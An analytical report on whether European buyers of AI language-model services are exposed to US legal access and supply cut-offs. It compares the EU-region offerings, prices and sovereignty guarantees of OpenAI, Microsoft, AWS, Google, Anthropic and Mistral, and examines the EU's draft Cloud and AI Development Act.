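On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, legal director of Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French permission. *Legal Director confirmed*, a trade-press report, quotes his reply as "No, I cannot guarantee that." ActuIA, a French AI news site, quotes a further answer from Microsoft's side: "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

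The admission helped European competitors, though it only described American law accurately. A later hearing produced some figures on how common such orders are. On 13 May 2026, Microsoft, Google and AWS testified under oath to a National Assembly inquiry chaired by Philippe Latombe, the member of parliament who is challenging the Data Privacy Framework in court. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records their answers.

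Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said that Microsoft had never disclosed data belonging to a European public administration, and that she knew of one case involving private companies in the last three years. Arnaud David of AWS said that Amazon had never given the American government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States in response to a request, including requests made under secrecy. Google's representative said that American law prevented the company from giving details on FISA requests, so its public report gives only ranges such as 0 to 500.

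These figures imply a tiny risk for an ordinary business. If Microsoft had only 30,000 business customers in Europe, one case in three years would mean a yearly chance of about one in 90,000 for the average customer. But that average understates the risk for a company that the American government has a reason to investigate. Latombe also doubted that anyone could publish exact counts of secret orders, and asked why Congress was debating FISA if it produced so little. The companies gave their figures under oath, but outsiders can't check them.

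The companies were less forthcoming about their legal duty to hand over data. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, repeatedly asked whether they would have to comply once a judge had confirmed an order and all appeals had failed. De Bilbao described Microsoft's commitment to challenge such orders and offered to answer in writing. David called the question hypothetical. Only Google's representative said plainly that his company would obey a judge's order from any country where it operates.

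European governments compel access too. Google receives nearly 15,000 requests a year from French authorities and answers about 80% of them. Under the EU's e-evidence regulation, adopted in 2023, an authority in one member state can directly order a cloud company in another to produce data, wherever the data are stored, so a prosecutor in Budapest could demand data from a French host. A European host therefore can't promise that no government will ever read a customer's data, only that the governments with power over it are bound by EU law and that the customer could challenge them in European courts.

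The same reasoning applies to other foreign owners. Richard notes that Chinese law requires companies to support the country's intelligence services at home and abroad. This would matter if the host were Chinese-owned, but not if a French host ran a Chinese open-weight model.

### Technical protections and their limits

De Bilbao and David both argued that a provider can't hand over data it can't read. This argument is sound for stored files but harder to rely on for language models.

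**Customer-held keys.** An insurer can encrypt its archive and keep the key itself, or leave it with a European company such as Thales. If an American court then orders the host to produce last year's claims, the host can supply only unreadable files. But encryption doesn't protect a letter in a prompt while the model processes it. Deleting the prompt straight after the answer may protect the insurer more, because a CLOUD Act order normally concerns data that the host already holds. A host that keeps prompts for 30 days to check for misuse gives up that protection. Deletion helps less against Section 702, under which agencies can collect communications as they occur.

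**Confidential computing** is meant to protect the letter during those seconds. The processor keeps the letter encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a sealed area that the host's staff can't open. Before sending anything, the insurer's software requests a signed statement from the chip identifying the program running there, and releases the key only if it is the expected one. For an open-weight model on suitable chips, this can keep the operator from reading prompts in normal use.

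Confidential computing still leaves the insurer dependent on American companies. The chip maker signs the statement identifying the program that is running, and the cloud company usually writes much of that program. An order could in theory require a change to the program, so the insurer would have to check every update. It could hardly do this for a model like Claude, whose developer does not publish its code or weights. Researchers have also broken such protections with physical access to the machine, which the host always has. The operator may also be able to read prompts that the service sends to a misuse filter or search tool outside the sealed area.

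**A local trustee** relies on ownership rather than encryption. In France, the telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini created Bleu, which runs Microsoft's cloud software. Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS, with no vote or veto. Since December 2025, S3NS has held SecNumCloud, a French security certificate that also requires protection from non-European laws. An American judge could still order Google to hand over data from S3NS, but Google should not have any.

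The arrangement is slow to build. Google's representative said S3NS took five years to reach a working product. Microsoft tried a similar arrangement in Germany from 2016, with a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary as trustee, but stopped accepting customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021. Language models make this harder because new ones appear every few months and each has to be installed on the trustee's own machines. A developer that keeps its weights secret must agree to place a copy there. If it refuses, the trustee can only forward prompts to the developer's servers, which defeats the purpose. The trustee also needs updates from the American supplier, which a foreign government could stop.

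### The risk of being cut off

A foreign government might leave the insurer's data alone but order the supplier to stop serving the insurer. A customer could face this supply risk even if it sent no personal data. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires a customer to use a supplier that is immune to foreign sanctions. Separate EU rules for financial companies do require the insurer to plan how it would stop using suppliers of critical services.

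The best-known case concerns the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The United States imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped its services to the court. The court has since decided to move to German open-source office software. The United States also sanctioned several of the court's judges, including Nicolas Guillou, who has described losing accounts with American companies such as Amazon and PayPal.

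Cut-offs can also follow European decisions. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, after the EU sanctioned it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

These were targeted measures, and an insurer in Leipzig is an unlikely target. A broader export restriction would be a greater concern for it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to many countries, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal, and restricted exports of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. No similar measure has stopped European companies from using American models, but the rule showed that the US government was prepared to treat EU members differently from one another.

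If the insurer uses a closed model through an API, a cut-off would stop its summaries immediately. AWS says its European Sovereign Cloud could keep running even if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world, but customers can't easily test that claim in advance. An open-weight model is safer, whatever its origin, because the insurer or its host already has a copy. The host's existing Nvidia chips would also keep working, although the host might struggle to buy more.

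### European hosts with American links

A European headquarters doesn't remove the risk of American legal access if the host depends on the United States in other ways. The most common dependence is on an American cloud supplier. A Dutch start-up may sell a European assistant but run it on Amazon's machines in Frankfurt. Its customers have a contract with the Dutch company, but Amazon runs the machines that process their data. An American company also runs the machines when a customer uses Mistral's models through Azure or Bedrock, so a host's list of sub-processors matters more than its advertised nationality.

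A European cloud company with an American subsidiary may expose its European data to American courts. The French company OVHcloud, for example, has a separate American subsidiary that runs data centres in Virginia and Oregon. American courts can clearly reach data stored there. Files in France are safer, provided that the subsidiary's staff can't retrieve them. If they can, a court may decide that the subsidiary controls the files.

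Foreign courts may also order OVHcloud's French parent company to hand over data. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order for account data linked to OVHcloud servers in France, Britain and Australia. French law restricts handing over such data outside official channels, but an Ontario court refused to cancel the order in September 2025, reasoning that the company did business in Canada. OVHcloud contested the ruling. An American judge could apply similar reasoning to any European host that sells to American customers. A host with no American staff or property would have less to lose by refusing.

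A European provider can become American-owned, as the Finnish language model developer Silo AI did when the chip company AMD bought it in 2024. An insurer that pays extra for European control should therefore ask for notice of any change of owner and the right to end the contract without a penalty.

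## European data centres run by American companies, and their price

By late 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google offered to run language models in Europe, and Anthropic did so through Amazon and Google. The usual surcharge was about 10%. The offers differed in how much else they kept in Europe, and several left out the newest models.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

Companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models can choose a European region, where OpenAI stores their data and runs the model. Using this region costs 10% more for models released since 5 March 2026. In Britain, Canada and Japan, OpenAI offers only local storage, so it evidently considers European demand large enough to justify the extra machines.

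OpenAI must first approve the customer. The customer must also agree to have its prompts and answers kept out of the misuse logs, which OpenAI otherwise holds for up to 30 days. This suits the insurer, though OpenAI reserves the right to resume logging to investigate severe risks.

The approval can be an obstacle for a small company. A developer with EU customers reported in a June 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How can an API customer become eligible for EU data residency?*, that they had contacted the sales team and received only an automated email about getting started.

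The European region also has gaps. On 23 November, OpenAI's list of models eligible for the region did not yet include GPT-6.2, its newest model. Billing data, usage statistics and support requests may leave Europe, so a claims handler who quotes Anna Weber's letter in a support request could send it outside Europe.

ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for office staff, has different terms. In *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises storage in Europe at no extra cost and says eligible customers can also keep the model's computation there. But other processing may happen elsewhere, so if the handler uploads Weber's letter as a PDF, a computer outside Europe may extract its text before the model in Europe processes it. The offer has improved quickly. In late 2025, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data*, OpenAI could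 keep the model's computation in a chosen region only in the United States.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud, Azure, without passing prompts to OpenAI. A customer can choose an EU "data zone", in which Microsoft may process a prompt in any member state. Uploaded files and misuse logs stay in the geography the customer picked, and the employees who review flagged prompts from European deployments work in the European Economic Area. But Microsoft may run batch jobs, which customers submit for later processing, anywhere in the world.

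In February 2025, Microsoft finished its EU Data Boundary for its office software and most other cloud services. According to Microsoft (2025), the project took several years and involved hundreds of product teams, and technical support data now also stays in the EU and the neighbouring EFTA countries, such as Norway and Switzerland. Customers pay nothing extra, according to Microsoft's *Empowering Europe* (2025).

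Staff can use virtual desktops running in Europe to reach some data inside the boundary without leaving a copy on their own computers. Microsoft describes this arrangement for data in which codes replace people's names. The GDPR still treats such data as personal, so a customer who wants no transfers at all would have to ask where those staff work and which company employs them.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

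Amazon's Bedrock can keep requests within the EU for only some models. On 1 November 2026, according to AWS's *Regional availability by models*, customers in Frankfurt could keep requests to Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within the EU. They could use the stronger Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, only through worldwide routing.

According to the same list, Amazon offered Mistral Large 3, a European model, in seven regions, including Virginia, Tokyo and São Paulo, but in none in Europe. It offered DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, in Stockholm.

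AWS gives no reason for the gaps, but a shortage of suitable machines seems more likely than a legal obstacle. American customers of Microsoft's EU zone can already use the newest GPT models there, and AWS also restricts Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to worldwide routing for Europe.

Anthropic does not offer European processing itself. Customers of its own API can choose between processing in the United States and anywhere in the world, and *Data residency* lists the United States as the only place for storage. To keep Claude in Europe, a customer has to buy it from Amazon or Google. The European Parliament, for example, uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock to make 2.1 million archive documents accessible, according to Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*. Google's cloud sells one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages, and only the first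 has Google's own regional options.

Claude's European option on Microsoft's cloud was still "coming soon" in November 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports European customers' reactions to Microsoft and Anthropic's launch of the service that summer. The service's endpoint was in Sweden, but the processing could happen anywhere. A consultant wrote on Reddit that a large Dutch bank had barred Claude on Microsoft's cloud for this reason.

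### Separately run clouds

Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, starting in Brandenburg, for buyers who want more than a European region of an ordinary American cloud. Amazon's *AWS Launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and Announces Expansion Across Europe* (2026) describes it as physically and logically separate from Amazon's other regions. Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU* reports an investment of €7.8 billion.

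Only EU residents operate this cloud, but Amazon.com owns all of the company that runs it, as european.cloud (2026) points out. The blog's conclusion that the cloud offers no protection against the CLOUD Act is probably too strong, because the separation could make it harder for the American parent to obtain data in practice, and an American court would take that into account. But no court has tested the arrangement, and the parent can still receive an order.

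The AWS European Sovereign Cloud offers few language models. When it opened, it had only Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro, with no Claude, Mistral or Llama, according to tecRacer's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026). Amazon later announced Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI for "the coming months", according to Fröhlich and Söldner's *AWS Sovereign Cloud*. On 1 November, AWS's list still showed none of these in the German region. Prices are close to those in ordinary AWS regions, though european.cloud had heard of a 15% mark-up that it could not confirm.

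In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a sovereign service for German public bodies, with a launch planned for 2026. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud, which runs Microsoft's cloud software in German data centres, was to host OpenAI's models. A European company would control the operation, as with the French trustees Bleu and S3NS, but it would still depend on American suppliers for the models and the cloud software.

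### Mistral's regional endpoints

In August 2026 Mistral introduced endpoints that guarantee where it runs the model. Customers can choose the EU endpoint, which uses data centres in EU and EFTA countries, or one in the United States. Both cost 10% more than the normal price. Mistral's *Regional inference* makes no commitment about location for the default endpoint, so a French customer who pays this French company the normal price may have requests processed outside Europe.

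Mistral's EU endpoint has limits much like those of its American rivals. Account, billing and usage data may be stored outside the EU. Batch jobs, file storage and agents (assistants that carry out tasks in several steps) don't work on the endpoint. Mistral says in its announcement, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, that "limited, safeguarded transfers to sub-processors" may occur outside the region. The insurer should ask which sub-processors Mistral means, just as it would ask OpenAI. Mistral also has a US endpoint, and this presence in the country makes it easier for American courts to put pressure on the company.

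In the same announcement, Mistral opened its platform to other developers' models, beginning with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mistral's *Pricing* lists GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written, nearly three times the price of Mistral Large 3.

eualternative.eu's *The State of European AI* (2026) mentions a pessimistic reading of this step, in which Europe's last big developer has given up on the race for the best models and now resells Chinese ones. Mistral has kept developing its own, however. EUrouter's *Mistral Large 3*, a reseller's page, carries a banner announcing Mistral Large 4, which came out after that article.

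| Offer | Kept in Europe | May go elsewhere | Main gaps | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, European region | Storage and inference | Billing, usage and support data | GPT-6.2 | 10% extra for recent models |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Stored content and the model's computation | Other processing, such as reading PDFs; logins | Test features; Codex Web, a coding tool | No extra charge for storage |
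| OpenAI models on Azure, EU data zone | Storage, inference, misuse logs and reviewers | Batch jobs | Claude has no EU zone | About 10% extra |
| Amazon Bedrock, EU routing | Prompts and answers | Anything sent by worldwide routing | Claude Fable and Mythos; GPT-6 | Often more than worldwide routing |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Infrastructure and operations | Data the American parent is able to obtain | Nearly all models but Nova Lite and Nova Pro | Close to ordinary AWS |
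| Anthropic's own API | Nothing guaranteed | Storage is in the United States | No European option | – |
| Claude on Google's cloud | Storage and inference at regional endpoints | Anything sent to the global endpoint | Anthropic names only Opus, Sonnet and Haiku | Can exceed the global price |
| Mistral, EU endpoint | Inference | Some transfers to sub-processors; account data | Agents, batch jobs, file storage | 10% extra |

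### What the 10% pays for

The surcharge also applies outside Europe. Anthropic charges 10% extra to keep a request in the United States, and Mistral charges the same for either region. Worldwide routing saves money because a supplier can use machines that are idle at night in other time zones. A customer who insists on one region gives up that saving. A European host whose data centres are all in Europe can't offer it, so its costs may always be closer to the higher price.

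Resellers' prices show the same pattern on Azure. Opper's *GPT-5.6 Terra* lists that OpenAI model at $2.00 per million tokens read and $12.00 per million written, or $2.20 and $13.20 if Azure runs it in the EU. The insurer sends about 900 million tokens of letters a year and gets back about 100 million tokens of summaries, so it would pay roughly $300 a year extra. In the earlier example, avoiding transfer paperwork was worth about €16,000 a year to the insurer. The American supplier can't charge nearly that much for EU processing, because a competing American supplier also offers it for 10% extra.

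This is bad for European hosts whose only selling point is location. A customer who cares only about the transfer rules can solve most of the problem for a few hundred dollars and keep an American model. The risk of foreign orders and cut-offs remains, and a European host has to charge for removing that risk.

### European clouds with models from anywhere

European hosts compete mainly by offering open-weight models. In August 2026 eualternative.eu listed sixteen European companies that sold access to such models. According to the site, specialised AI clouds such as Nebius and Nebul usually add new models within days, while general-purpose cloud companies often offer older ones.

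Hosts can sell strong open-weight models, but the strongest come mostly from China and the United States. eualternative.eu judged that Mistral's latest model at the time was still weaker than the world's best, which by then included Chinese open-weight models. This matters less for a host than for Mistral, since a host can switch to whichever open model is best that month. Its customers then give up only the difference in quality between the best open model and the best closed one, and they pay much less per token.

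EUrouter's *Microsoft Foundry (Sweden Central)* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, at $9.60 per million tokens read and $48 per million written through Microsoft's EU zone. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol is listed at $2.40 and $12. GLM-5.2 would cost $1.54 and $4.84 on Mistral's EU endpoint, including the surcharge. At these published prices, a billion tokens, a tenth of them written, would cost roughly $13,400 with Astra, $3,400 with Sol and $1,900 with GLM-5.2.

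### The buyer's test

A buyer should prefer the European provider if

quality lost < price saved + expected legal cost avoided + expected switching cost avoided

Quality lost is the cost to the buyer of the extra work and mistakes caused by the weaker model. The expected legal cost is the cost of justifying an American-owned supplier, plus any fines or disputes weighted by their probability. The expected switching cost is the probability of having to leave a supplier suddenly, multiplied by the damage. European hosts also fail or drop models, so only the difference in this probability between American-owned and European suppliers counts.

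The three buyers below compare GLM-5.2 on Mistral's EU endpoint with an American model in a European region. All figures except the token prices are invented and are in thousands of dollars a year.

| | Marketing firm | Bank | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality lost | 60 | 250 | 500 |
| Price saved | 12 | 75 | 58 |
| Legal cost avoided | 1 | 60 | 100 |
| Switching cost avoided | 1 | 150 | 800 |
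| Total gained | 14 | 285 | 958 |
| Better choice | American | European, narrowly | European |

**Draft quality matters most to the marketing firm.** It uses a billion tokens a year on Astra. If each of its 40 writers spent 30 extra hours a year fixing weaker drafts from the European provider's model, at $50 an hour, the firm would lose $60,000. The European provider would be the better choice if each writer lost fewer than seven hours. The firm handles little personal data and could change supplier in a week, so the legal and switching terms hardly matter. A better open model could therefore win it over, but a new court ruling on data transfers probably wouldn't.

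The bank's choice depends on how much more likely an emergency move is with an American supplier, which nobody can measure. The bank has 25 million routine letters a year, or 50 billion tokens, and would otherwise use the cheaper Sol. If the European model causes one more letter in a thousand to need rereading by a clerk, at $10 each, the bank loses $250,000 a year. An emergency move would cost it $5 million. If the bank thinks such a move is three percentage points more likely with an American supplier, it should choose the European one. At two points, the expected extra cost of moving falls to $100,000 and the American supplier is the better choice.

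This helps to explain why banks reach different conclusions from the same facts. A bank with a contract and tested software for a second supplier could switch at much lower cost, so it would have less reason to pay for European control. Financial companies must plan their exit from critical suppliers, which pushes banks to prepare a second supplier. That duty may weaken the case for a European main supplier while creating demand for a European backup.

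**The ministry chooses the weaker model because service from an American supplier is more likely to be cut off.** Its thousand officials each lose ten hours a year by using that model, and the lost time costs $500,000. But if a sudden loss of service stopped the ministry from paying benefits, the damage might reach $80 million, and it estimates that an American supplier adds one percentage point a year to that risk. It should choose the American supplier only if it thinks the extra risk is below about 0.4 points.

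If the ministry's alternative is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud rather than an ordinary American region, it would be comparing GLM-5.2 with Nova Pro, a model from 2024. The European provider probably offers the better model in that case, so the ministry would give up nothing by choosing it. American suppliers are strongest where they sell their newest models from an ordinary European region, and weaker in the separate clouds they built for the most cautious buyers.

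### Products that came late or not at all

Foreign companies have also delayed or withheld products in Europe for legal reasons. Google postponed the EU launch of Bard, its first chatbot, in June 2023 after questions from the Irish data protection authority, and released it there a month later. Meta postponed its assistant in June 2024, when the same authority objected to training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. It released a limited version in March 2025. Both delays stemmed from the GDPR. Apple delayed its AI features in the EU until spring 2025, but blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms.

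Meta went further and in 2024 stopped licensing Llama models that process images to companies based in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. It extended the ban to Llama 4 in 2025, and AWS still lists Llama 4 only in American regions. This hurt European hosts in particular, because the licence still let Europeans use finished products that contain the model. An American company could build a service on Llama 4 and sell it in Paris, but a host based in Paris could not run the model.

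There is little evidence that these gaps brought European sellers many customers. Most lasted from a few weeks to about a year, which is short for a company that has to vet a new supplier. Consumers could use other American products, and in 2026 eualternative.eu still described ChatGPT as the dominant AI brand among casual users, with Mistral's Le Chat as the nearest European equivalent.

Claude lacks a European option on Microsoft's cloud for commercial rather than legal reasons, and buyers who need one may use a competitor's models instead. InfoQ quotes an IT architect in cancer care who needed guaranteed EU processing. The architect's organisation was using OpenAI's models on Azure and asking when Claude would meet the same standard.

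## Public purchasing rules that favour European control

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act gives a French company an advantage over an American one that meets the same duties. The European Commission writes in its draft *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), published on 3 June, that the AI Act does not address sovereignty, meaning control over the technology Europe depends on. It also concedes that GDPR enforcement made public bodies tighten their contracts and transfer rules but did not end their dependence on foreign suppliers.

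Governments can favour European control when they buy services. A ministry may fear that an American court could order its supplier to hand over files under the CLOUD Act, or that sanctions could end the service. It can then write conditions on ownership, staff or software into its tenders. Companies that fail these conditions may still sell to other customers, so how much the conditions help a European host depends on how many public bodies adopt them and how much those bodies spend.

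### France's ownership rule and the dispute over an EU version

SecNumCloud is a security qualification that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, grants to cloud services. Since 2022 it has also required providers to have their head office in the EU and limited shareholders from outside the EU to 24% each and 39% together. Government policy steers French ministries towards qualified services for particularly sensitive data, and a 2024 law added a duty to protect such data from foreign authorities.

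An American company cannot obtain the qualification for a cloud that it owns. S3NS runs Google's software but could obtain it because Thales controls S3NS. The ownership rule applies to the cloud provider, so a qualified host could run a Chinese open-weight model.

France wanted a similar rule for the whole EU. In 2019 the Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to draft a certification scheme for cloud services, known as the EUCS. Drafts from 2022 and 2023 reserved the highest grade for providers free of foreign control. The Netherlands and Ireland were among the governments that objected. CCIA, a trade body whose members include Amazon and Google, called this requirement discriminatory. ENISA's 2024 draft dropped the requirement, and a group of European companies including Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Airbus protested.

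The EU had still not adopted the scheme by June 2026. The Commission concluded that it should treat cybersecurity and sovereignty separately. In January 2026 it proposed replacing the law behind the scheme (European Commission, *The Cybersecurity Act 2*, 2026). It moved the ownership question into the Cloud and AI Development Act.

### The Commission as a customer

The European Commission wrote sovereignty criteria for its own purchases. In April 2026 it chose four groups of suppliers to sell cloud services to EU institutions, for up to €180 million over six years. Its *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) describes a scale from SEAL-0 (no sovereignty) to SEAL-4 (a European supply chain required from chips to software). Bidders had to reach at least SEAL-2, which means they follow EU law without the customer having to add its own technical protection.

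Three of the four winners reached SEAL-3, because a company outside the EU cannot block their service. The fourth, a group led by the Belgian telecoms company Proximus, reached SEAL-2. It uses S3NS, and therefore Google's software, as well as services from Mistral. According to The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026), this award suggests that foreign technology can count as sovereign if European companies control its operation strictly enough.

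The Commission also gave each bidder an overall score based on 48 criteria, which its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) groups into eight categories, including one for data and AI. A bidder therefore needed both a minimum grade and a good score. Other public bodies may use the method but don't have to.

### What the four levels would demand

The Cloud and AI Development Act would make a similar method compulsory for public buyers across the EU. It defines four "Union assurance levels", which do not match the SEAL grades despite the similar numbers. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) require providers at every level to have an establishment in the EU and keep their infrastructure and customers' data there, although below level 4 a public buyer can ask for something else.

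| Level | Who checks | Foreign owner | Staff and support | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider itself | Allowed, with one exception | Support from outside the EU allowed under safeguards | Must meet current security standards |
| 2 | An independent auditor, every year | Allowed if the owner cannot read data, disrupt the service or impose foreign sanctions | In the EU; EU citizens available if the buyer needs them | Full list of components; audits of security-relevant foreign code; a plan for replacing it |
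| 3 | An independent auditor, every year | Excluded, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country | EU citizens; support staff must live in the EU | As level 2 |
| 4 | An independent auditor, every year | Excluded | As level 3 | No foreign company may control its development |

The exception at level 1 concerns providers that must report software flaws to their home country's government before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so the condition would probably exclude Chinese-owned clouds.

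Several services on sale in late 2026 would fail Level 1 as they stand. The Commission counts usage records and login details as customer data. OpenAI's European region and Mistral's EU endpoint both let usage data leave the EU, and Mistral's may also run the model in EFTA countries such as Switzerland. A city that wanted a library chatbot on Mistral's endpoint would have to agree to these exceptions explicitly, or Mistral would have to change the service.

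At levels 3 and 4, the auditor would examine who controls the provider. The provider would have to list every owner with at least 5% of its capital or votes, along with veto rights, important loans and very long supply contracts. An auditor would ask about an agreement like Mistral's with Microsoft, though a large contract alone would probably not amount to control.

The Commission could admit providers from an "associated" country to level 3 if the country met six conditions. It would need a GDPR adequacy decision that covers the service, and it would have to keep its own market and public tenders open to European cloud companies. It would be ruled out if it could make the provider cut off customers, if it had power over the provider that conflicts with EU rules on access to non-personal data, or if its laws forced the provider to apply foreign sanctions or hold back its best technology.

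The United States would fail several of these conditions under its current laws. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has conceded that American companies will struggle to reach the top levels while the CLOUD Act is in force. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and Britain, which seem more plausible candidates because all three have adequacy decisions.

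### Who would decide, and for which purchases

Two decisions determine whether a host can sell to a public body: the level of its service and the level the buyer needs.

A host would apply to the authority in its home country. For level 1 it would submit its own declaration, which other countries would accept automatically if the host is a small or medium-sized company. For higher levels it would choose and pay an auditor, and the authority would then have 60 days to assess the evidence. Authorities in other member states would have another 60 days to object, and the Commission would settle disputes. Once approved, the host could sell at that level throughout the EU.

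Each member state would decide which level its public bodies need. Within a year of the law's entry into force, and every two years after that, it would identify activities that help preserve "public order". These could include border control, policing, defence, and services in sectors such as energy and health. The state would assign these activities level 2, 3 or 4, based on how sensitive the data are and the likely effects of foreign access or a sudden interruption. All other activities would stay at level 1.

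Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that the assessment remains the member states' responsibility, but the Commission would write the method and could override a level it considered inappropriate. A ministry that had to change supplier would have at most 12 months to do so.

A city's library chatbot would therefore normally need level 1, while an assistant that summarises asylum files for the border police would need at least level 2. Either buyer could depart from the rule if no suitable approved service existed, a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bid, or compliance would be disproportionately expensive.

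Buyers of innovative cloud services and AI systems would also have to award points for "Union added value", such as the use of software, models or chips developed in Europe. The Commission suggests at most 15 of 120 points, and under the draft the criterion must not be decisive. It could still change who wins a close tender. For example, if a tender awards 60 points for price, multiplied by the lowest price and divided by the bidder's own, a European host with 12 more added-value points than an American rival that scores the same on quality could charge up to 25% more and still match the rival's total.

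### Where the proposals stand

None of this was law in December 2026. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on the text as equals (European Parliament, *Cloud and AI Development Act*). In July the Socialists and Democrats, one of the Parliament's main groups, chose the Italian member Nicola Zingaretti to follow the proposal (Magenta, 2026, *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing*). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the proposal as legislation in progress on 18 November.

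The rules would apply one year after the law enters into force. If that happened at the end of 2027, a ministry might not have to leave an unsuitable supplier until late 2029. A European host that pays for an audit now would be taking a risk, because lawmakers can still change the conditions.

The Commission's 2026 work programme also included a reform of the general procurement rules. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had promised in 2024 that such a reform would allow a preference for European products in strategic sectors. If the reform covered cloud services and AI, it could help European bidders more than a 15-point criterion, but it could also complicate tenders. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, which comments on the June proposal, the Belgian law firm Eubelius warns that EU purchasing rules are already becoming a complex patchwork.

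### Who would gain

*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026) concludes that the draft would probably preserve the status quo. It estimates that about 70% of public-sector activities would fall under level 1, where an American company with an EU subsidiary and a Frankfurt data centre can compete. At that level, European ownership would give a host little advantage beyond any added-value points.

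They also find that level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements involving American hyperscalers. How much room depends on the auditors, because a foreign-owned provider would have to show that its owner cannot gain access to customer data. Microsoft France's legal director could not give a similar guarantee under oath, so an ordinary American-owned region ought to fail a strict audit. The separately run AWS European Sovereign Cloud has a better chance of passing. The provider would choose and pay the independent auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The main safeguard is the other countries' power to object.

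Level 3 would exclude Amazon's cloud because of its owner, but perhaps not S3NS. Under the annexes, joint ventures between European and foreign companies can qualify, and Google does not control S3NS. To qualify, Google would have to let auditors inspect security-relevant source code, and S3NS would need a tested plan for replacing Google's software. American companies could therefore earn licence fees from level 3 services run by European companies. Level 4 would probably exclude S3NS too, since Google controls how the software develops.

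Warso and Irion worry that the levels could set a maximum as well as a minimum. A town might want European control for its welfare records but be unable to require it because its country does not class welfare as a matter of public order. They recommend removing the public-order condition, or at least defining it broadly.

That recommendation carries a legal risk because a World Trade Organization agreement generally requires the EU to open covered public contracts to American bidders. The Commission relies on the agreement's exception for public order, but a preference for European owners in every purchase, including library chatbots, would be much harder to defend under that exception. The ownership rule's narrow scope disappoints supporters of European control, but it may allow the rule to survive a trade dispute.

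Other critics consider even the narrow version discriminatory. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, several European organisations support the proposal, while most objectors come from outside the EU. The discrimination argument is weak for level 1, which depends mostly on location and how the provider operates. It is stronger for level 3, where an American-owned company could do everything required of a European one and still be ineligible. The Commission responds that the risk comes from foreign laws, which a company cannot change.

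Another objection is that the 27 countries could assign different levels to the same activity, so a host might need level 2 to serve the Dutch tax office and level 3 to serve the French one. The Commission accepts that this could undermine the system and therefore wants to write the method for assigning levels. For sellers, though, the draft would probably reduce fragmentation, because one approval would count in all 27 countries. A German host currently needs a separate French qualification to serve French public customers with sensitive data.

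In *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, the international law firm CMS asks lawmakers to avoid weakening innovation and competition. Public buyers would also have less choice, since a ministry limited to levels 3 and 4 could not normally buy Claude or GPT as an ordinary service from an American company. The earlier example suggests that the ministry may still benefit overall if losing a supplier would harm it badly. A city library would not benefit in this way, and the draft sensibly leaves it free to use an American model.

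### What the rules ask of a language model

The levels grade cloud services, but the draft does not state how they apply to a model running on one. A chatbot or API that a supplier operates would probably count as a cloud service, since the EU's definition is broad enough to include ready-made software. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own servers would not be buying a cloud service, so it would not need a graded supplier.

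The conditions do not mention model weights. The rules on software borrow a definition based on computer code, and weights are numbers that code reads, so it is unclear whether they count as software. If they don't, a French host could run Alibaba's Qwen at level 4 for a defence ministry. If weights do count as software, Qwen would probably fail that level because a Chinese company controls its development, and so would every American model. A developer such as Mistral would then gain greatly. Parliament and the Council could settle the question by adding one sentence to the rules.

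The annexes mention models mainly in connection with training data. From level 2 upwards, the provider may not let a foreign company use data generated by the service to train AI. Warso and Irion point out that this rule does not expressly protect all customer data, such as the asylum files themselves, or stop a European provider from training on them. The list of audit evidence is stricter, as it includes a contract clause limiting the use of data to delivering the service, but the list is only indicative. Auditors may also ask for a model card, a document describing the model's version and training sources.

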